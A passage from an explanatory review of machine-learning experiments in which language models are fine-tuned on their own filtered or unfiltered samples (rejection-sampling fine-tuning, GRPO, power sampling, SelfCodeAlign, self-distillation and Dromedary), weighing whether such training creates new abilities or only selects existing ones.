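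For RFT, the base model wrote 192 answers per question, or 19,200 for a set of 100 questions. GRPO also used 19,200 answers, in 300 steps of eight questions with eight answers each. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods therefore had the same number of answers checked against the same answer key. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each training set and only one recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain a GRPO lead. Each method had three runs per training set, with different random seeds.

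A further version, iterated RFT, ran three rounds on the curated questions and drew new samples from the latest model before rounds two and three. Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that ignored correctness. One rewarded any complete response that stated an explicit final answer, and the other rewarded answers at random.

The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on 300 unseen problems with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling, averaged over eight answers drawn at random from the model's distribution. The last column gives the percentage of the first 100 test problems that the model solved at least once in 64 samples.

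| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| RFT, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| RFT, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Iterated RFT, curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
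| GRPO, format-only reward | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

Single-round RFT barely changed the base model's greedy accuracy, while GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than RFT on every training set. RFT did raise sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points. But the format-only reward raised it by almost 18 points without any information about which answers were correct, so RFT's gain may reflect better formatting more than better reasoning. The random reward made the model much worse. GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy therefore seems to depend on rewarding correct answers, although each control was run only once.

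RFT partly taught the model when to stop. Chaudhry's first version left the end-of-sequence token out of training, and the share of validation answers that hit the length limit rose to 36%. Chaudhry then restarted the runs with the token included, and the final RFT models hit the limit on fewer test answers than the base model did.

### Why so few hard examples survived

Hard questions made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied 595 of the 7,961 answers that RFT kept, or 7.5%. Chaudhry pooled every correct answer, so each question contributed answers in proportion to its acceptance rate. About 9% of the 6,528 samples on hard questions remained after filtering and removing duplicates, compared with about 58% on the rest. Five questions had no correct answer in 192 attempts.

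GRPO's advantage was largest on the 100 hard test problems, where the base model scored 29.0%, the single-round RFT models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. Capping answers at ten per question, as ReST-EM does, could have raised the hard questions' share of the training data to as much as 30%. Chaudhry acknowledges that a cap might have narrowed the gap between RFT and GRPO.

Before training, Chaudhry predicted that RFT on the curated set would recover most of GRPO's lead, because the set contains only the questions that give GRPO a signal. Instead, RFT trained on that set scored 2.7 points below RFT trained on the full mixed set. GRPO led RFT by 10.9 points when both trained on the curated questions, and iterated RFT, which uses fresh samples, recovered 3.2 of those points. The remaining gap reflects several differences that the experiment cannot separate, including that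 GRPO learned from wrong answers, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate, and drew more samples.

### A failed recovery is not evidence of creation

Judged by greedy accuracy alone, this self-sample test failed, because RFT did not match GRPO. But the last column of the table shows that the base model already had the ability to solve these problems. It solved 98% of them within 64 attempts, slightly more than any trained model did. The acceptance rate of about 9% on hard training questions corresponds to roughly 3.5 bits of selection, which is small by any reasonable standard. GRPO made the base model's occasional successes reliable, which RFT failed to do even though it had access to the same kind of successes.

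A failure to recover a behavior can therefore result from a weakness in the recipe, such as how it weights questions or handles wrong answers. To argue that post-training created the behavior, a researcher also needs evidence that the base model practically never produces it.

The 98% figure should be treated with some caution because the program checks only the final number, so some successes may be lucky, and allowing 64 attempts makes the test easier to pass. Even the model trained on random rewards solved 91% of the problems within 64 attempts. With only 100 problems, the differences of a few points in this column are within the uncertainty.

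Truncation also affects the comparison. Answers that hit the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's models, which wrote longer answers, hit it on up to 10.3% of test answers in a single run. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every truncated RFT answer were counted as correct and every truncated GRPO answer as wrong. On a separate set of longer and harder problems, GRPO's models ran out of tokens on 20% to 55% of answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

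The experiment covers one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model, trained through a small add-on. Evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, so the 3.2-point gain from iterated RFT is only suggestive. Chaudhry cites two 2025 studies, by Xiong and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues, in which filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO. Their methods took new samples from the current model at every iteration, and Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems instead of 100. RFT's failure here may well be specific to small, fixed sets of samples.

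### What many attempts show about reasoning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this kind of comparison on a larger scale, measuring pass@k before and after RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL-trained models were better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. The mathematics experiments started from models with only pretraining, but those on code and images started from models that had already been post-trained.

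Guessing by the starting models does not seem to explain the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. On a harder competition set, they could judge only six problems per model, and found valid reasoning in five of the base model's and four of the RL-trained model's. They found the same pattern in code, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

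They also draw the stronger conclusion that RL-trained models use only reasoning paths already in the base model's distribution. The direct evidence is more limited. They had both models write 16 answers to each of two competition problems, and found that the base model gave the RL-trained model's answers about as much probability as the more probable of its own answers. This result is consistent with selection, but two problems are too few to establish the conclusion for all reasoning.

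RL can also make some problems harder to solve. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, first-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to "boundary" problems, which the base model usually fails on a single attempt but can solve with repeated attempts. Training makes the model rely on some ways of solving a problem and drop others that would have worked.

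This pattern has exceptions. Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM model beat its starting model at every value of k they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its base when the training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems. Here, a curriculum designed by people counts as outside information, because they decide what the model practises and when.

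### Matching RL without training

If RL mostly makes a model's better answers more frequent, a different way of sampling might have a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this without changing the weights or using an answer key. It samples from the "power distribution", which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

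Sampling from the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while another has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three answers, each with an overall probability of 0.2. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings and favors the second, because 0.6² is greater than 0.4². The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete answers and favors the first opening, which leads to the most probable answer, because 0.4² = 0.16 is greater than 3 × 0.2² = 0.12.

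Karan and Du approximate the power distribution because nobody can calculate it over all possible answers. Their program has the model write part of an answer, then rewrite everything after a randomly chosen position. The program keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens. On MATH500, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

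They compared the results with those of GRPO models trained on MATH. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, which the GRPO training did not cover. The figures are the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
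| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, and low temperature alone recovered between half and two thirds. Comparing an RL-trained model with a base model under ordinary sampling can therefore greatly overstate how much new ability RL creates. In Chaudhry's experiment, switching from random sampling to greedy decoding alone raised the untrained model's score from 42.5% to 67.3%.

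Karan and Du's method selects samples using the base model's own probabilities, so the filter adds almost no outside information. The exception is α = 4, which they chose because it worked best. The method is not a self-sample test because it trains nothing, but someone could run that test without an answer key by fine-tuning a base model on such samples.

The evidence covers few models, and one that Karan and Du call a base model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been instruction-tuned. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval, comes from that model, whose accuracy on the benchmark GRPO had reduced. On the two Qwen models, GRPO scored higher than power sampling on MATH500 and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

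The method improved general helpfulness much less. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests with GPT-4-turbo's answers, Qwen2.5-7B won 7.1% of comparisons with ordinary sampling, 8.6% with power sampling and 7.6% after GRPO. Sampling a base model's most probable answers more often seems to bring out mathematical reasoning far more readily than it produces a good assistant.

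### When an expert's solutions enter

A year later, the same group reported in *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) that a fine-tuned model still outperforms its starting model even at very large k. They interpret this as learning that goes beyond sharpening existing abilities. However, their training data contain information that RFT and ordinary GRPO lack.

RFT and GRPO train a model "on-policy", on text that the model itself generated. (For RFT this is strictly true only at the start, since the model changes while its samples stay the same.) Off-policy data come from another source, such as a person or a stronger model. Karan and colleagues start from off-policy solutions, some from existing datasets and some from OpenAI's GPT-5. These solutions are privileged information, which the model is given while it prepares its training data but not when it answers test questions.

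In their method, the model reads an expert's solution and writes one in its own words. A program then cuts this text at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest with the expert's solution still in view. The program keeps or rejects the new version, favoring text the model would be likely to write without seeing the solution. After ten rewrites for each block of text, the researchers fine-tune the model on the results, with the expert's solution removed from the prompt. The method resembles STaR's rationalization, but the hint is a full worked solution instead of a final answer.

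This procedure aims at the same filtered distribution as RFT, so in theory it is pure selection. But Karan and colleagues designed it for questions where correct solutions are too rare for rejection sampling to find. If a model would solve a question once in a trillion attempts, finding a correct solution takes about 40 bits of selection, which here come from the expert's solution. The procedure also doesn't fully reach the filtered distribution. The training text was still moving closer to the starting model as the number of rewrites rose to ten, so it probably kept some traces of the expert's version.

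The result at large k comes from chemistry questions with solutions written by GPT-5. The paper calls the starting model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a base model, although it had already been through post-training. On some problems, the success rate rose from zero across all sampled attempts to as high as 67.2%. This is good evidence that training created an ability the starting model didn't show within that sampling budget, but the ability plausibly came from GPT-5. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern when they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The pass@k curve of that version stayed well above the base model's, while the curve of a version trained with RL did not.

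For mathematics, Karan and colleagues did start from a model without post-training, Qwen2.5-3B. Its accuracy on the harder MATH problems was 31.5%. Fine-tuning on the original expert solutions lowered it to 24.3%, GRPO raised it to 45.7%, and fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions raised it to 49.5%. As with ReST-EM, correct solutions helped more when their wording was close to the model's own. The model wrote all the rewritten solutions, but it based them on the expert ones, so describing the training data only by who wrote it would leave out the expert's contribution.

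## Code models trained on their own programs

Researchers can filter code without an answer key by running it to check whether it works, and the model can write the tests itself. Requests for code are also closer to an assistant's everyday work than the mathematics problems used for RFT, because the model must read a plain-language request and reply with a program and usually some explanation.

### SelfCodeAlign

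In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) trained CodeQwen1.5-7B, Alibaba's base model for code, on tasks, answers and tests that the model had written itself. Current models score far higher, but the experiment is still useful because it started from a base model and varied the filter.

1. Collect short Python functions, called seeds, from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code.
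2. Have the model list the programming concepts in each seed, such as pattern matching or data type conversion.
3. Have it write a new task from those concepts, with a difficulty level and a type of program picked at random.
4. Have it write several answers to each task, each with its own tests.
5. Run every answer against its tests, and keep one passing answer per task, chosen at random.
6. Fine-tune the original model on the tasks and the kept answers.

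This produced about 74,000 pairs of tasks and answers. On HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval programming problems with many more tests, the model's first-attempt score rose from 45.7% to 67.1%. The same model reached only 50.6% when trained instead on OctoPack, a carefully filtered set of real code changes and the messages programmers wrote to describe them.

Alibaba also released its own post-trained version of the model, which allows the comparison needed for the self-sample test. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

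| Benchmark | Base model | SelfCodeAlign | Alibaba's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 45.7 | 67.1 | 77.7 |
| MBPP+ (short functions) | 60.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| EvoEval (altered HumanEval problems) | 36.2 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 21.8 | 23.4 | 25.0 |
| ClassEval (whole classes) | 23.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 32.4 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
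| CanItEdit (editing existing code) | 38.4 | 39.0 | 39.9 |

Training on self-written data closed about two thirds of the gap to the chat model on HumanEval+ and a little under half of the gap on data science. Alibaba has not disclosed how it trained the chat model, so the remaining gap could come from better data, stronger models' answers or RL.

Alibaba has not published CodeQwen's pretraining data either, and it may have included assistant-like text. But the method also worked on StarCoder2-15B, a base model with public training data. Training on its own programs raised the model's HumanEval+ score from 37.8% to 55.5%. An earlier version of the method had turned the same model into StarCoder2-Instruct, which scored 72.6% on the original HumanEval. CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, which is more than four times as large, scored 72.0%.

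### What the execution filter added

To measure the effect of the filter, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37,000 seeds and changed only how they chose the answers.

| Answers used for training | Number of answers | Share passing their own tests | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.7 |
| Failing answers only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9 |
| Random answers | 15,600 | 24% | 61.6 |
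| Random answers, all tasks | 27,700 | 24% | 61.6 |
| Passing answers only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2 |

Training on programs that had all failed their tests raised the HumanEval+ score by 12.2 points. Training on random answers raised it by 15.9 points, and training on passing answers raised it by 19.5. The filter therefore added 3.6 points, which is less than a fifth of the improvement and equals six of the benchmark's 164 problems.

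Failing a test is weak evidence that a program is wrong, because the model wrote the tests too. One task in the paper gives three as the number of times "aba" appears in "abababa" without overlap, but the correct count is two. A correct program would fail a test based on that error, and a wrong one could pass. The "failing" set therefore probably includes many good programs, which would make the filter look less useful than an accurate one.

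The filter also changed which tasks the model trained on. Only 15,600 of the 27,700 tasks had a passing answer, and those were probably the easier or clearer ones. The random set of the same size seems to come from all the tasks, since its pass rate matches the full set's. Some of the 3.6 points may therefore come from better tasks rather than better answers.

How the model wrote its tasks mattered at least as much. When it wrote them directly from the seeds, without listing concepts first, the final score was 59.8% instead of 65.2%. Using random code snippets as seeds instead of carefully filtered functions lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

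### Its own programs or a stronger model's

Wei and colleagues also generated data this way with five base models of different sizes, and trained several of them on one another's data. CodeQwen1.5-7B reached 65.2% with its own data and between 48.8% and 59.1% with data from the other four. DeepSeek-Coder-33B also did better with its own data (65.9%) than with CodeQwen's (62.2%).

The three weaker models each did better at least once when trained on a stronger model's data than on their own. StarCoder2-3B, the smallest, scored 35.4% with its own programs, 34.1% with those of the slightly stronger Llama-3-8B and 42.1% with those of DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Training data close to the model's own style seems to help, as Singh and colleagues found for mathematics, but data from a much stronger model can help more.

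In another comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the 74,000 tasks that CodeQwen had written. CodeQwen scored 65.9% when trained on those answers and 67.1% when trained on its own, a difference of two problems. Only CodeQwen's answers had gone through the execution filter. Its filtered answers were about as useful to it as GPT-4o's unfiltered ones, but this doesn't show that the 7-billion-parameter model writes better training data than GPT-4o.

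### What came from outside the model

Human programmers wrote the seeds. Wei and colleagues started with 5.4 million documented Python functions and kept about 250,000, dropping those that returned no value, failed an automatic type check, resembled benchmark problems or nearly duplicated other functions. They also used StarCoder2-15B to reject functions with poor documentation, so when they trained CodeQwen, a different model had helped select its seeds.

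The researchers also prepared 21 worked examples of the whole process. The prompt included eight when the model listed concepts and wrote tasks, and one when it wrote answers. That example showed the model how to mix explanation with code and finish with tests. The fine-tuning data leave the example out, so this step is a form of context distillation.

One of the resulting answers opens with "Here's how you can create the `EmailProcessor` class", then gives the code and explains each method. This is how an assistant writes, and the base model may have picked it up from the example. The 24% pass rate doesn't indicate how often the model would have answered this way without the example.

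The interpreter contributed less. It could check whether a program passed the model's own tests, but it had no independent record of the correct output. At a pass rate of 24%, keeping only passing answers is about 2 bits of selection per answer.

### Following instructions, or writing code on request

SelfCodeAlign's training tasks and benchmarks all required code. The results therefore show that the model became better at writing programs on request, but not whether it would explain a historical event, hold a conversation or refuse a harmful request. Hewitt and colleagues found that a base model trained only on poems would also write recipes, so some wider effect is plausible, but a coding benchmark such as HumanEval+ cannot detect it.

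Code editing comes closest to testing a different kind of instruction, because the model receives a file and a request to change it. The average score barely moved, from 38.4% to 39.0%. The model improved by 2.7 points at fixing bugs and 2.3 points at improving existing features, but got 3.2 points worse at adding new features. If training had taught the model to follow instructions in general, its average would probably have risen more, although Alibaba's chat model gained only 1.5 points on the same benchmark.

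### Training on one unchecked program per problem

If failing programs can improve a model, checking the programs may be unnecessary. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, tested this at Apple with a method they call simple self-distillation. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They removed empty responses and one-line stubs but did not run the programs.

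Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-attempt accuracy rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent contest problems. On the hard problems it rose from 18.3% to 33.6%, and the chance of solving one within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Five other models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points on the full set.

All six starting models, which the paper calls "base" models, had already gone through post-training, either to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. The experiment therefore can't show how a base model becomes an assistant. It is still useful as a control for the self-sample test, because it shows that a model's score can rise by 12.9 points when the training signal contains no information about which programs are correct.

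Training only on code had side effects in the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because the model often wrote a block of code instead of giving a final number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost almost 16 points on tasks in Shell, a command language. The two 30-billion-parameter models changed little outside competitive programming. In these experiments, training on one kind of request sometimes made a model worse at recognizing another.

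### A filter on tokens

Zhang and colleagues' sampling settings filtered individual tokens, though they did not filter whole programs. Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes the probabilities more even when T is above 1 and less even when T is below 1. Truncation then removes the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

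Qwen3-30B-Instruct generated its training samples at a temperature of 1.6, with top-k set to 20 and top-p to 0.8. At each position, these settings made the probabilities of the most likely tokens more equal and excluded the rest. Fine-tuning on such samples teaches the model to avoid the excluded tokens even when the sampler allows them.

This kind of filter can move a model further than a check on whole answers. If truncation keeps 95% of the probability at each position, it applies only 0.07 bits of selection per token, but this adds up to about 37 bits over a 500-token program, compared with 2 bits for SelfCodeAlign's execution filter. Almost none of this is outside information, because the model's own probabilities determine which tokens survive, and people chose only the few numbers that set the rule.

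Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, as when the code so far reads `if n ==` and the model has to supply a particular value. At a "fork", several continuations are reasonable. The body of a function might start with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, each leading to a different solution. Ordinary sampling applies one temperature to both, so a temperature low enough to avoid errors at locks makes the model repeat the same approach at forks, and raising it to get more variety causes errors at locks.

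They illustrate this with a small simulation in which success requires one right choice at a fork and then three at locks. At each lock, the right token starts with a probability of 75%, and 15 wrong tokens share the rest. Training on truncated samples leaves only two tokens and raises the right one's probability to 94.8%. The chance of getting through all three locks rises from 42% to 85%. At the fork, the same rule leaves five options, so the model can still try different approaches.

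Training changed Qwen3-30B-Instruct in a similar way. Its most probable tokens held more of the total probability, and raising the temperature spread sampling over more of those tokens than before.

### Could better sampling do the same?

If the training samples differ from the model's normal output only in their sampling settings, changing those settings might be enough without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the original models at a range of temperatures. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained version beat the best of these scores by 11.8 points. The lead was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but only 2.2 and 1.1 points for the two Qwen reasoning models.

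They argue on theoretical grounds that any standard combination of temperature, top-k and top-p keeps some number of the top-ranked tokens and raises their probabilities to the same power. It therefore cannot move a good token above a bad one or apply different rules to locks and forks. Training can do both because it changes the model's probabilities.

However, the sweep covered only standard settings, applied once. If the trained model fit its training samples perfectly, it would reproduce the original model's output under the temperature and truncation used to generate them, and testing it would apply temperature and truncation a second time. Applying both rounds to the original model, without any training, would show whether sampling alone explains the improvement. If the result did not match the trained model, the difference would have to come from imperfect fitting or from generalization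 between problems.

Another of their experiments points toward the second explanation. They raised the training temperature to 2.0 and turned truncation off, which produced mostly gibberish. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Training on these outputs still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's accuracy from 42.4% to 48.1%. With perfect fitting, this training would be equivalent to doubling the original model's temperature, so the original could achieve the same result at a higher temperature. Unless a temperature outside the sweep would do equally well, the training must have changed the model in ways that the ideal formula leaves out.

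The sweeps over training settings used LiveCodeBench v6 itself, so part of the headline gain may come from choosing settings that suit that benchmark. On the larger, older v5 set, Qwen3-30B-Instruct still improved from 45.8% to 54.3%.

### When unfiltered samples do harm

Other researchers have trained models on their own unfiltered code and found no gain, or a loss. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3-4B, an already post-trained model, answer about 9,200 programming questions and judge its own answers. The judging had three stages:

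- guess the question from the answer and compare it with the real one
- look for factual and logical errors
- decide whether the answer fully solves the problem

In the strictest version, the model wrote eight answers per question and judged each one five times at every stage, and an answer had to pass every judgment.

Training on unfiltered answers lowered the model's score on LiveCodeBench from 45.1% to 43.0% on v5 and from 37.5% to 36.4% on v6. Training on answers that passed the strictest filter raised the scores to 49.0% and 41.9%. A weak filter, with four answers per question and one round of judging, left the model slightly worse than before training. In mathematics and science, however, even unfiltered answers helped. For example, they raised the score on the 2026 AIME problems by 3.0 points, compared with 10.0 for the strictest filter.

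This seems to contradict the Apple result. The sampling settings may partly explain the difference. Lee and Liang sampled at temperature 0.8 with p = 0.95, which changes the model's distribution less than the settings Zhang and colleagues used for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The two teams also used different models, problems and training recipes, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

The largest loss comes from software agents, which work through a task by reading files, editing code and running commands. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-4.6, a post-trained model, on its own attempts at tasks built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Training on unfiltered attempts lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 60.8% to 9.0%, while training on filtered attempts raised it to 61.8%.

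The model wrote its own training data, so the collapse cannot have come from copying another model's mistakes. It may have happened because the model often failed on these long tasks, and training on those failures spread the same habits to tasks it could previously solve.

The filter in this experiment mainly prevented damage, although it used a lot of outside information. GLM-4.6 scored each attempt by comparing it with the change that human programmers had made, and its comments could guide up to three further attempts. Even with this information, filtered training raised the average over five benchmarks only from 0.405 to 0.421, and two of the five scores fell.

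### How accurate the filter has to be

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the filter's accuracy while keeping the number of training examples fixed. They first trained their models, which appear to be Qwen3's released chat models, on some reference solutions, so this is another study of models that had already learned how to respond.

In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video games from short descriptions. A strict filter kept only games that launched without errors, which 73 of 888 did. A lenient filter required only that the game engine open the project and quit, and it removed just one game. The model was then trained for one round on the reference games plus 67 games that had passed one of the filters. With the strict filter, the share of new games that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%. With the lenient filter, it was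 8.6%. Adding 67 copies of reference games instead lowered the share to 5.6%, so extra training on correct examples doesn't explain the gain.

The researchers then gave Qwen3-4B introductory programming problems with hidden tests. Its score rose from 20.4% to 25.5% after training on programs that passed every test, and to 22.5% after training on programs that passed at least half but not all. Training on programs that only had valid syntax left the score at 20.3% and made the model less likely to solve a problem within eight attempts.

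They also mixed correct and incorrect programs in fixed proportions. Training on correct programs alone produced a gain of 7.39 points. The gain was 3.59 points when half the programs were correct and 1.89 when a quarter were, so over this range it was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. The result comes from 23 training runs and 470 test problems, far more than in most experiments of this kind.

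Rejecting correct programs did almost no harm. When the researchers hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and selected the same number of training programs from the rest, accuracy changed by 0.03 points. When a quarter of the training programs were incorrect ones that the filter had accepted, accuracy fell by 1.58 points. For RFT, a strict filter is therefore better than a lenient one, as long as enough samples remain for each problem.

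Marking errors do more harm in GRPO, because it pushes the model away from every answer marked wrong. When the researchers marked a quarter of the correct programs as failures during GRPO training, the model's programs passed the real tests 60.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% when the marking was accurate.

These gains still look like selection, because the supervised model could already write the games, though rarely. On four of the video game tasks, it had produced no working game in 32 attempts, while the model after three rounds of training succeeded on all four. With 512 more attempts per task, the supervised model succeeded 3, 5, 15 and 23 times. It needed 25 to 35 attempts to match the trained model's chance of success in one.

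### Why the unfiltered results disagree

The table compares each experiment's results with and without a filter on whole answers. All figures are percentages, but the benchmarks differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Starting model | Before | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, HumanEval+ | CodeQwen1.5-7B, base | 45.7 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
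| Zhang and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v6 | Qwen3-30B-Instruct, post-trained | 42.4 | 55.3 | – |
| Lee and Liang, LiveCodeBench v6 | Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, games that launch | Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 8.8 | 8.6 (lenient filter) | 13.6 |
| *daVinci-Agency*, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.6, post-trained | 60.8 | 9.0 | 61.8 |

A base model has more to learn from a failed program than a post-trained model does. A failed program can teach it as well as a correct one that a request calls for an answer, that the answer should contain a complete program, and where to stop. A post-trained model already behaves this way, so unless the sampling settings add something, it mostly needs to learn which programs are correct, and that requires the filter. This would explain why training on failing programs raised CodeQwen's score by 12 points, while training on syntactically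 valid but wrong ones did not help the supervised Qwen3-4B. It is only a hypothesis, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including who wrote the tests.

### The controls a self-sample test needs

These results suggest that a model's gains from filtered training may not come from the filter, so a self-sample test needs an unfiltered control with the same questions, prompt, sampling settings and training recipe. However, an unfiltered set is usually larger than a filtered one and contains more of the hard questions. A random filter removes this difference by keeping as many answers to each question as the real filter did, but choosing them at random. The comparison then measures only the effect of which answers were kept. SelfCodeAlign's random set matched the filtered one in size but apparently not in tasks, so its 3.6 points are hard to interpret. Training on only the rejected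 answers is a useful addition because it shows how much a model can learn from them.

In a decoding-only control, the researcher runs the original model without further training, tries different temperatures and truncation rules, including those used to generate the training samples, and compares its best result with the trained model's. For a base model, the control should also include the prompt used to generate the samples, since worked examples in the prompt can be enough to make a base model act as an assistant. If the prompted base model does as well as the trained one, training has only made permanent what the prompt and settings could already produce.

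## Answers written under stated principles: Dromedary and SIGMA

Running a program shows whether it works, but there is no such check for advice, explanations or refusals. Researchers can instead describe a good answer in the prompt, have the model write answers that fit the description, and train it on those answers with the description removed. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, did this with LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, and named the resulting assistant Dromedary. The paper prints its main prompts in full, so readers can see how much of Dromedary's behavior the prompts already contained.

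### Questions from 195 seeds

The questions came from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), a method in which a model writes its own training tasks. The researchers started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an answer. They prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, with eight instructions at a time, six of them written by people, and had it write more. GPT-3 then answered its own instructions, with worked examples in the prompt. The researchers used simple rules to remove near-duplicates, tasks about images, and answers that only repeated the input.

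This was already close to a self-sample test, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on unseen tasks. An early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations scored 40.8. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 often ran on with repetitive text, so part of the gain probably came from learning to stop. One of the researchers checked 200 training examples and judged only 58% of the answers correct, but wrong answers could still teach the format, as with CodeQwen's failing programs.

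For Dromedary, LLaMA-65B wrote 267,597 questions this way. Sun and colleagues added 20 seed questions of types they expected a model to get wrong, such as questions about the future, live information or the law. LLaMA then generated topics for each type and wrote another 99,121 questions about them.

### Sixteen principles and five worked examples

LLaMA answered the questions using a prompt of about 1,800 tokens that contained 16 principles and five worked examples. The researchers wrote the principles themselves, drawing on Anthropic's Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Under these principles, the assistant should steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics (principle 1), admit what it does not know (principle 7), and recite related paragraphs from sources such as Wikipedia (principle 8).

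In each worked example, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" that describe the question and name the principles that apply, then answers. LLaMA continued the pattern for each new question.

In one of the examples, a user asks who will be president of the United States in 2025. In its internal thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. It begins its answer with "As an AI language model", says its knowledge ends in September 2021, and declines to predict the winner. It then writes "However, I can give you the following information" and gives a numbered list.

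ChatGPT already wrote this way at the time. The prompt supplied the idea that the speaker is an AI system, its knowledge cutoff date, and the habit of offering an alternative after a refusal. Three of the five examples open with the same five words.

The trained Dromedary reuses this frame. When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, it answers "As an AI language model, I am unable to provide specific instructions", then offers "the following information" in a numbered list. Its answer to a coding request opens with "Sure! Here is the program", as does the coding example.

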